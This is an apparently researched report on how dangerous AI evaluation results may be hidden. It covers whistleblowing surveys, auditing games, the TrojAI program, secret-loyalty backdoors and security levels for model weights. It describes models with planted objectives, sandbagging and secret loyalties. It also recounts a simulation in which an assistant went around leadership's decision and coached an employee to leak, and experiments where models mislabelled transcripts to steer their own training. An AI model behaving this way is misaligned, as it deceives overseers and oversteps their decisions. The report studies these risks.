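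The account, if accurate, concerns what the companies disclose to the public and regulators. It isn't evidence of suppression inside the companies, since employees know about the results and executives apparently do too. Both companies have warned in general terms that development is moving too fast to keep safe, but regulators can't learn from a general warning which model escaped which control. One remedy under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use, which would reduce the danger from outside users but leave even fewer people able to report a problem.

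### Safety research that stays unpublished

AI companies also hold back research that isn't about a particular model or incident. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, collects what current and former staff have said about this. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety work internal, but is much less sure why, and thinks innocent reasons probably explain most of it.

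Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, says it publishes most of its work on extreme risks, though he says he may be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Google DeepMind places a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish, but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

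Companies have several good reasons to keep safety research private. Publishing a working method for defeating a public model's safeguards would help criminals. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them could speed up less careful competitors. Papers that describe AI misbehavior may end up in the training data of later models and, on one hypothesis, encourage the same behavior. An early result may be wrong, and false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. Perhaps the most common reason is that nobody has time to write the work up.

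The essay calls withholding safety work for bad reasons "safety hoarding". A company might keep a technique to itself to be known as the only safe company, or hide an effective safeguard because it costs too much and critics would ask why the company wasn't using it. A study of self-driving car companies, cited in the essay, found that their staff regarded safety data as a competitive advantage rather than a public good. The essay describes incentives for AI companies to hoard safety work and cites scattered testimony, but it gives no documented example of an AI company doing so.

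Most of the good reasons for withholding a finding apply to publishing it openly, but much less to telling a regulator, an outside assessor or the company whose model is at risk. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear how binding that agreement is.

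Fear of raising a false alarm deserves the most suspicion as a reason for delay, because it is reasonable but easy to abuse. The manager in the invented example could use it to justify the repeat test. A fixed date for telling someone outside the team, whether or not the result has been confirmed, would allow time to recheck it without an open-ended delay.

### No known case of a lone researcher

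None of these cases involves a lone researcher who hid a dangerous finding from an AI employer, and neither do the court cases and leaks at Google, Meta, Mistral, ByteDance and xAI. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such concealment never happens.

Cases in which an insider hides a result are less likely to become public. Sattizahn, Savage, Robinson and Axios's sources all came forward to accuse their companies or warn about them, and someone who hides a result has no reason to do that. As in other insider cases, the employer may not know of the act or may prefer to keep it quiet. The incident that Anthropic missed shows how long a record can go unread even when nobody is concealing it and the company is actively looking.

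If each such concealment had a 2% chance of becoming public, and there had been 50 of them, the chance that the public would have heard of none would be about 36% (0.98^50). The 2% is invented, and a higher figure would make the absence of reports stronger evidence that such cases are few. At 10%, the chance of hearing about none of the 50 would be about 0.5%.

A better reason to think lone concealment is uncommon is that teams usually run dangerous-capability evaluations. Several people write the questions, run the model and grade the answers, so one person rarely handles a result alone. But this depends on how each company organizes its tests, and it applies less to findings from ordinary internal use.

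## What surveys show about who reports and who stays silent

When a team tests a model, one member can hide a dangerous result only if the others keep quiet. The best evidence on how often colleagues keep quiet comes from surveys of US government employees. There is much less evidence about staff at AI companies.

### Federal employees

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, surveyed random samples of federal employees in 1992 and 2010. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), the Board's report, compares the results. In 1992, 13,432 of 20,851 people answered (64%), and in 2010, 58% of the 71,970 people approached did. Both surveys asked whether they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency, or direct evidence of it, in the past year. The share who said yes fell from 17.7% to 11.1%.

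Of those who had seen something, 40% did not report it in 1992 and 35% did not in 2010. Telling a friend, relative or coworker counted as reporting, so those who told no one with the power to act may not have been a minority. In 2010, 33% told their immediate supervisor, 20% a higher supervisor, 5% their agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) and 0.6% the news media. Respondents could choose several answers, so the share who told anyone with the power to act is between 33% and 65%.

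Most of these cases are very different from a dangerous AI model. The largest group, 39%, concerned badly managed programs, and only 4.6% concerned a danger to public health or safety. When the Board asked all respondents what would encourage them to report, 97% said a danger to people's lives would be important. AI staff may therefore be more willing to report a dangerous finding than civil servants are to report waste, if they believe the danger is real.

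### Two counts of fraud cases

Two large studies of fraud are based on cases rather than opinions. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. Examiners volunteered details of frauds they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the cases are not a random sample. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and so exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Organizations with a hotline or similar channel typically found a fraud after 11 months and those without one after 17, though organizations with hotlines may also be better run in other ways.

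*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined all 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, only 6%.

The victims differ between the two studies. In 90% of the ACFE cases, someone stole or misused the employer's own resources, so the employer had good reason to welcome a tip. Dyck and colleagues studied frauds by companies, which more closely resemble an AI company hiding a finding from its regulator.

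Neither study shows how likely an employee is to speak up, because both start from frauds that came to light and don't count the colleagues who knew and said nothing.

### What happened to those who reported

In a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey, 43% of the federal employees who had made a report said they had been identified as the source. Of those identified, 44% said nothing happened to them, 7% said management gave them credit, and 22% said they suffered a reprisal. When the Board asked a slightly different question, covering both reprisals and threats, about 36% said yes, almost the same share as in 1992. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that in 1980, 55% said nothing had happened and about 11% said they got credit. Legal protection grew over those thirty years, but the experience of people who reported did not visibly improve.

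The most common reprisals in 2010 were milder than dismissal. Of the roughly 400 people who perceived a reprisal or a threat of one, 64% said that coworkers or managers had shunned them, 54% reported verbal harassment or intimidation, and 50% reported a poor performance appraisal. Nine percent said their agency had fired them, which puzzled the Board because it had surveyed only current employees. The sample excluded anyone who had lost a federal job for good, so the true rate of serious reprisals may be higher.

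It could also be lower, because some people blame a bad appraisal on a report that had nothing to do with it. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) quotes the Board's own warning about its later data: "we cannot use it to state what actually happened". Perceptions also swing a good deal. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023), the share of all federal employees who had seen or experienced retaliation against a whistleblower was 8.1% in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021. (The Board revised the 2021 data in September 2025 and, as a notice from the Merit Systems Protection Board explains, will not update the report.)

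None of these figures covers the civil service since 2025. In June 2025, *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle*, from the public employee advocacy group PEER, reported that disclosures and retaliation complaints were rising fast, while the White House had removed the leaders of several bodies that handle them, including the Board.

Whistleblowers in famous cases have fared worse. According to the business magazine CFO, Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases where they could name the employee who exposed a fraud, the company had allegedly fired the employee, forced a resignation or significantly changed the employee's duties. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation (it's a range because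 some cases had missing information), and four received death threats.

| Group | Share reporting reprisal | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees identified as the source of a report, 2010 | About 36%, including threats | People who had left the government |
| Named employees who exposed fraud at large US companies, 1996–2004 | 82% | People whose reports never became public |
| 30 notable whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | 57–67% | Obscure cases and reports that failed |

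The federal figure is probably the best guide of the three for an evaluator who takes a bad result to her manager, and the 82% is probably the best for one who publicly exposes her company. Most people hear only about public cases, so they may overestimate the risk of an ordinary internal report. This matters because half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organization, although more than 80% had turned to an outsider by their last report.

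### Staff at AI companies

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by a firm called Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting (the gradual release of shares to an employee). The 82% figure is striking, but it is one of the least reliable statistics about AI workers.

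The question covered safety, capability and accuracy together, so the 82% includes people who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim. It also includes people who kept quiet in one meeting and raised the matter the next day. A reader would need to know how many people the agency surveyed, where they worked and how it found them before applying the figure to the companies that build advanced models.

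The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has interviewed current and former staff of the leading companies. Its 2025 post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many interviewees don't know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures directly. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, which fits what the federal employees described. At the time, five of the six companies AIWI examined had not published their policies.

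These were interviews, not a survey, so "many" has no percentage attached. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization are also likely to trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The interviews are decent evidence that some staff don't know how to report a danger, but they can't show how many.

AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey that might answer this. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI can take part, and the questions cover barriers to speaking up, channels for disclosure and how companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI uses controlled recruitment and trivial questions that only insiders could answer to keep out impostors. It plans to publish a report.

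Such a survey has to give up some accuracy to protect respondents. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so the results may not show which company has a problem. Staff with a grievance may be more willing to answer than others. The most frightened staff may not answer at all, particularly if they notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata to detect fake responses.

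### Reasons for silence, and what might change them

In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its survey respondents how much each of 21 considerations would affect their decision about whether to report if they saw wrongdoing or a danger the next day.

The most common concern was doubt about the evidence. Having enough proof would matter at least to some extent to 74% of respondents, and 58% would worry that the problem might not be serious enough. In AI testing this doubt is often reasonable, as with the graders who couldn't agree whether a model had given thirteen useful answers or nine. The remedy is to ask for less certainty, and the Board recommends that managers invite any reasonable suspicion, look into it, and thank the person even if it turns out to be wrong. At least four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute, for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025),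 that their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain, though this helps only if employees have read the policy.

More than half (54%) would be influenced by a belief that nothing would be done. A company can weaken this belief by telling people who report a problem how it responded, and by publishing how many reports it received and what the outcomes were. According to AIWI, none of the major AI companies published such figures in mid-2025.

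Fear ranked lower, with 37% concerned about suspension, demotion or dismissal and 39% about some other form of retaliation. The Board concluded that personal consequences matter less to employees than whether a report will have an effect. This conclusion rests partly on a separate question, in which only 62% said that protection from reprisal was important in encouraging them to report. That figure looks too low, because the published answers to the question add up to 77%, while those to similar questions add up to about 100%. The share who called protection "somewhat important" appears as 2.5%, which is probably a misprint for about 25%. Correcting it would raise the 62% to about 85%, not far below the 90% who wanted something done about the problem.

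Confidentiality is the usual remedy for fear, and 80% of respondents called it important. It works badly in a small team, because a manager who knows that only two people saw a result can guess which of them reported it. One inspector general advised people in that position to let investigators reveal their names, since retaliation is easier to prove when the boss certainly knew who had reported. Who receives the report also matters. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

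Legal protection may not be enough by itself. According to CFO, employees exposed 21% of the corporate frauds before a 2002 law protected them and 16% afterwards. With 216 cases in total, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The Board's list includes loyalty to colleagues and to the organization. Relationships with coworkers would influence 41% of respondents, harm to the agency's reputation 36%, getting someone into trouble 33%, and seeming disloyal 32%. Training about legal rights probably does little for these people, because they are not mainly afraid for themselves. Several inspectors general suggested that senior leaders tell staff that reporting is part of the job, and the Board wants agencies to praise whistleblowers publicly. Only 22% of respondents expected praise. An AI company could go further by automatically sending every test result to someone outside the project,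 so that nobody has to accuse a colleague.

The federal survey is least useful on pay, because civil servants don't own shares in their agencies, as many AI employees do in their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. A company can remove this threat by letting people keep the shares they have earned, even if they later criticize it.

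*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves when they all gain from a rise in the company's value. It suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and bonuses for complying with the safety framework.

Governments can also pay people who report. Under a 2010 law, the SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, described in Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?*, found that this provision cut the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12–22%. Such a reward depends on a fine, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing.

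Finally, 34% of the federal employees said they might not report a problem because they thought someone else already had. That assumption seems more reasonable to each person when more people have seen the result, so a whole team can be more likely to stay silent than its size suggests. A company can name one person who must report each result, and show the rest of the team that the report arrived. This is probably the easiest of these remedies, and it doesn't require anyone to be brave.

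### Why stated intentions are a poor guide

Most of these reasons come from people imagining a situation they were not in. In 2010, 62% of all respondents said they would be very or somewhat likely to blow the whistle on their own supervisor, and 68% on a coworker in their group. Among those who had seen wrongdoing in the past year, 33% had told their immediate supervisor and 5% the inspector general. The groups differ and the questions don't match exactly, so the gap doesn't measure how many people failed to act as they had predicted. It is still a reason to doubt a staff survey in which nearly everyone says they would speak up.

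Hypothetical survey questions remove much of what makes reporting hard. Respondents are told that there is wrongdoing or danger, whereas a real evaluator has an ambiguous transcript and a colleague who thinks it's harmless. Respondents also risk nothing by saying they would report, and most people know which answer sounds decent. They make a single decision, while someone with a real finding can keep putting off reporting until tomorrow without ever deciding to stay silent.

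People may also misjudge their motives. Only 16% of the federal respondents said a cash award would be important in encouraging them to report. Dyck and colleagues studied what employees did, and concluded that money helps explain which of them exposed fraud. They also concluded that rewards for revealing fraud against the government brought more cases to light without encouraging frivolous lawsuits. Corporate employees may care more about money than civil servants do. But Beri and Baker also found signs of a financial motive in 27% of their cases, even though rewards were rarely available, so it would be a mistake to rule out rewards because few people say they want them.

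## Experiments on finding what a model's developers have hidden

Even if everyone who saw a dangerous result keeps quiet, another team can test the model again. In the invented example, the manager hides a report but doesn't change the model, so a second team that ran the same forty tasks would probably also get about thirteen useful answers. Finding the danger is much harder if someone has altered the model so that ordinary tests don't detect it.

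In almost all the experiments, one group of researchers plants a property in a model and another group looks for it. The second group's success depends heavily on what it can see and what it already knows.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to identify it. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that methods that examine a model's internal activity could recover the objective.

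Four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models to test it on. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and would rarely disclose it. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

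| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Unusual ways of prompting the model, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A way to adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools for reading or adjusting the models' internal activity helped less than asking the models more varied questions. On the easiest group of models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that best resisted confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The investigator was part of the problem, because it often left a useful tool unused or followed a false lead from one.

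Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist, so an automated audit today might do better. But ten guesses is a generous allowance, because an auditor who brought a company ten suspicions, most of them wrong, would have trouble persuading anyone to delay a launch.

One of the 14 behaviors is a particular problem for evaluators. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through chat alone, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model when it used one of the better tools.

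Audits work well when a model does not try to hide. In a blind test by Anthropic, a human auditor working with an AI agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage work from two harmless ones, and put the chance that the three were saboteurs above 97%. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors in a game at the UK AI Security Institute could not reliably tell which models were doing it.

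### The TrojAI program

The longest series of such experiments is TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced in 2019. A trojan is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams wrote detection software and a government laboratory ran it on models the teams had never seen. Only some of the models had trojans. The software could examine the whole model but not its training data, which is usually also true for a company that gets a model from someone else.

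The main score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Reese and colleagues list scores from 17 rounds for methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. The best team scored at least 0.86 in 16 of the rounds and 0.71 in the other, which was on network security.

In the April 2024 round on language models, the top four teams all scored a perfect 1, but the organizers had included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers later tried the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In a similar check on an earlier question-answering round, the typical score fell by less than 0.05, so the problem doesn't affect every detector.

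False alarms persisted throughout the program. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can flag these as trojans. An alarm therefore isn't evidence that an employee tampered with the model, and a company that treats it as evidence could accuse an innocent engineer. Repairing a suspicious model isn't enough either. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because some of the trojan may survive the repair.

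The program did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters, models built for advanced reasoning, or AI agents. Today's most advanced models are agents that reason at length, and they almost certainly have far more parameters. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because nobody can search every possible input for a trigger.

One of their experiments also shows how much it helps to already know the secret. The evaluators trained a simple test to detect when a trojan was active from a model's internal activity. Its median score was 0.993, but they could train it only because they had examples containing the trigger.

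### Models that secretly serve someone

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, lists an AI company's executive and hostile governments among the possible beneficiaries. It also mentions a widely available model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though such behavior is not necessarily deliberate.

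Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models of this kind, in three sizes. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit one politician. They did so in about 70% of conversations designed to bring out the behavior, and almost never when the circumstances were slightly different. The researchers then tried five kinds of prepared test, such as questioning the model directly, and varied how much the auditor knew.

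| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty, by test and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The circumstances in which the loyalty appears | 0% |
| The politician it favors | 0–17% |

Each test produced only 30 answers per model, so a zero from one test is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. Zeros from every test on every model are much stronger evidence that the true rate is low.

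Auditors who knew both the politician and the circumstances were only checking for behavior they could already describe. With that knowledge, an automated auditing tool brought out the behavior in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with an unaltered copy of the smallest model, so a suspicious answer is weak evidence without an unaltered model for comparison. Comparing how often a model favored different politicians worked better. In the prepared tests, which used the same knowledge, the middle-sized model favored the target politician in 18% of answers and each of four others in 4–8%.

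Testing every possible beneficiary in every possible situation would be impractical. A whistleblower who could name the beneficiary might therefore help an audit more than a better testing tool would.

Looking at the training data also helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 read random samples of it and rated how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 samples with the worst rating were harmful. At about 6%, 3 of 5 were, and at about 3%, 1 of 3 was. These counts are small, but one correct flag can be enough to start an investigation. The company that trained the model can easily run this check, but an outsider would need the company to hand over the data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade it.

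### Searching when there may be nothing to find

The investigator in AuditBench always knew that its target had a planted behavior. The 2025 game also had no harmless models designed to mislead the teams, which Taylor and colleagues note as a difference from their own game. TrojAI and Anthropic's sabotage test included clean models, but everyone involved knew that others were not clean.

An auditor of real models doesn't know this, and most models probably have no planted secret. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 had one, and a test caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It would flag 9 models with a secret and 99 without, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. These figures are invented, but a test that looks good in a game could easily perform this badly in practice.

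The hidden properties were also artificial. Researchers added them to existing models through narrow extra training, which may leave traces that make them easier to find than a tendency that developed gradually. But a large company has more skill, money and data for hiding something than these researchers had. The success rates therefore can't simply be applied to real cases, and it isn't clear whether the real rates would be higher or lower.

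None of these experiments tested the simple case, in which a company leaves its model unaltered and keeps quiet about a bad result. In that case, the main obstacle is probably a lack of access rather than a lack of detection tools, as it was for the investigators who could not run OpenAI's research model.

### AI systems as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo by the safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that an AI model with authorized access can leak, steal or sabotage just as a person can. Many government rules on insiders apply only to "a person" or "personnel", so programs that watch for human insiders may not cover models. The memo recommends testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and defining in advance what behavior would end its access.

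The memo cites other groups' experiments and reports none of its own. It overstates the similarity between AI models and people when it calls the risks from them "functionally indistinguishable." An employer can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaves, which is impossible with a person. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy the company runs.

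Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study had already compared misbehaving models to a trusted coworker who suddenly starts working against the company. In its scenarios, models consistently chose harm over failure, but only after the researchers had closed off the ethical options.

A newer simulation deals much more directly with hidden test results. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. The company was about to announce that a new model could withstand a certain attack at a given strength. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed at a tenth of that strength. The head of evaluations asked Atlas to move the older results to a personal archive. Atlas refused and took the matter to the team lead, then to the company's leadership.

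Leadership replied that it had seen the files and was confident in the result, and Atlas accepted the decision. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that the boss was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a detail that appears only in the transcripts. After the launch, the head of evaluations resigned and the older results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

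Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was already asking questions. It gave her the evidence, listed the ways a person could get it out, and offered her every document it had. It also warned her about the risk to her job and told her she didn't have to act. Atlas drafted a question for her, and although she was afraid of being fired and sued, she eventually posted it in a channel shared with other companies. Researchers there asked Anthropic to repeat the test.

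This is one transcript, which Lynch and colleagues picked after searching for striking behavior. They also ran a version of the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. The model itself sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of the 260 runs, three of them with Claude Opus 4.7 and none with Opus 4.5. They had no reliable way to count how often a model coached a person to send it instead.

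Maury Shenk, who runs another AI company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up scenarios like this to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. His first point is fair, because the instructions told Atlas to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", and the invented history included praise for raising concerns. But the researchers forbade the simulated colleagues from suggesting a leak, so that idea came from the model. The simulation is good evidence that a model can behave this way, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often one would.

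### A safeguard or a new risk

Until it was ordered to stop, Atlas did what a company should want from an employee who finds a hidden result. An assistant that reads the team's files could notice that a test is missing from a report. It has no shares or career to lose, and it needn't worry about seeming disloyal to a friend. A manager who wanted to hide the thirteen answers would also have to hide them from the assistant. On this view, training models to ignore such omissions would remove a witness that is hard to intimidate.

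The main objection is to what Atlas did next. A model that overrides a decision for a good cause could also override one because it has misunderstood the evidence or been shown a forged file. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that the case was "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical. He also asked who would be accountable, since nobody had told the model to leak anything and much of what persuaded Jenny, who would be the one to lose her job in a real company, came from the model.

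The two arguments are partly compatible. A company can let a model report concerns to several people inside the company, including someone outside the project, while blocking the model from contacting outsiders or recruiting staff to do so. That would keep most of the benefit when one manager hides a result, but it would not help when the leadership is hiding it, as in the simulation. In that case the two arguments do conflict. For now, it is probably better to leave disclosure outside the company to people, because nobody yet knows how often models would be wrong.

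Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues weakens the case for relying on a model as a witness. They asked AI models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they told the models that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the false label, "compliant", in 62–86% of cases. When the researchers instead told Claude Opus 4.8 that "compliant" labels would be used to discourage refusals, its rate of false labels fell from 74% to 3%.

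Four models from other companies gave false labels in only 1–14% of cases. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower rates don't mean that the other models are more honest in general.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to suppression as people practice it. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged that the refusal had happened, then gave the wrong label because of what the right one would lead to. A manager who reports nine useful answers instead of thirteen to save a launch is doing much the same thing. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut the Claude models' false labels to 7–23%, partly because several of them often declined to give a label. A company that uses a model to check its test results should let it decline to label a result, and should have people review every result it declines to label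 and some of those it does label.

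## Access controls and what companies report about them

Colleagues, outside testers and AI assistants can uncover a hidden finding only if they have access to it. Controls against theft mostly work by reducing what each person can access. An AI company needs to guard against both concealment and theft, but a rule that helps prevent one can make the other easier.

### How access controls stop a thief

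The most basic control is least privilege, which gives each person only the access their job requires. People can't copy files they can't open, and there are fewer people to investigate after a theft. But staff may keep their old permissions when they change roles, so someone has to remove those permissions. The rule also doesn't stop a person whose job requires the access, such as Ding, who had permission to open the documents he took.

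Two-person authorization covers part of that gap. If copying weights requires a second person's approval, a thief must recruit or fool a colleague. Fooling one may not be hard when the approver gets dozens of routine requests a day and has never seen a bad one. US nuclear weapons sites use a stricter version. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, explains that the people in charge of items such as nuclear explosives must have an unobstructed view of each other or of the items, a much stronger check than clicking "approve" on a screen.

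Limits on outgoing data rely on the large size of model weights, which run to terabytes for the most advanced models, according to the research organization RAND (2024). At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to leave the company's network, which gives a security team time to notice. Some experts RAND interviewed thought this control extremely useful and easy on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Keeping data in also depends on correct settings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment for letting its models reach the internet in the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

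A limit like this hardly affects documents, because they are so much smaller than weights. The thirteen transcripts in the invented example would take only seconds to transfer out. The control therefore blocks a thief who wants the weights without blocking a whistleblower who wants to show a regulator a test result, but it does little to protect trade secrets written in ordinary text.

Compartmentalization, which divides information so that few people see the whole, is better suited to those. A thief inside one team gets one part of a training method and has to guess the rest or find accomplices on other teams.

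Staff vetting is meant to keep likely thieves away from the weights. A check at hiring isn't enough, because most known insiders became threats after they were hired. The US Energy Department keeps evaluating many of the people who work with nuclear material for problems, such as alcohol abuse, that could impair their judgment. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to the government's vetting programs. Those programs can draw on records that a company can't see, but the Army could have drawn on such records about Bruce Ivins and didn't.

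None of the five controls does much about suppression, because a manager can soften a report without going near the weights.

### RAND's five levels for weights

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways someone might try to steal a model's weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop, and draws on interviews with 32 experts to suggest measures for each. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

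| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Least privilege; a record of who opened what |
| 2 | One capable professional with weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive actions |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with months and up to $1 million; insiders | Insider-threat program; approval by several people; software that lets staff use weights but makes copying difficult |
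| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; advanced insider-threat program; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a top state's support | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; supervised access for everyone |

Insider-threat programs, which look for signs that an employee may do harm and decide how to respond, first appear at level 3. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet level 2 with guarded data centers and encrypted disks and still have little protection from its own engineers.

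RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs at level 3 because defending against either costs about the same. That makes sense for a disgruntled employee acting alone, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service also has the service's resources, and stopping that employee would presumably require level 4 or 5. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

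The levels are based on expert judgment, and nobody has tested whether a company at level 3 loses fewer secrets than one at level 2. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed on the top two. At the extremes, some thought level 3 would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are still useful as a shared vocabulary, because a company that claims "level 3" commits to more than one that claims "industry-leading security".

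### Ideas are harder to lock up

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These insights are worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance by half about every eight months.

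An insight can be short enough to pass on in conversation, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The extension lists 44 attack vectors, or ways insights could leak, six of which are specific to insights. They include former employees, a glance at somebody's screen, and friendly questions that lead a researcher to say too much. Experts at the study's workshop were most worried about leaks through people, including employees who reveal something by accident.

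The five levels for insights disrupt daily work more than those for weights. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly basic good practice. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company adds exit procedures for departing staff and protection for whistleblowers. An insider-threat program again starts at level 3, with screening of new hires, spot checks and software that looks for unusual behavior. Researchers can no longer use their own devices or plug in external drives, and the company sorts its secrets into formal compartments.

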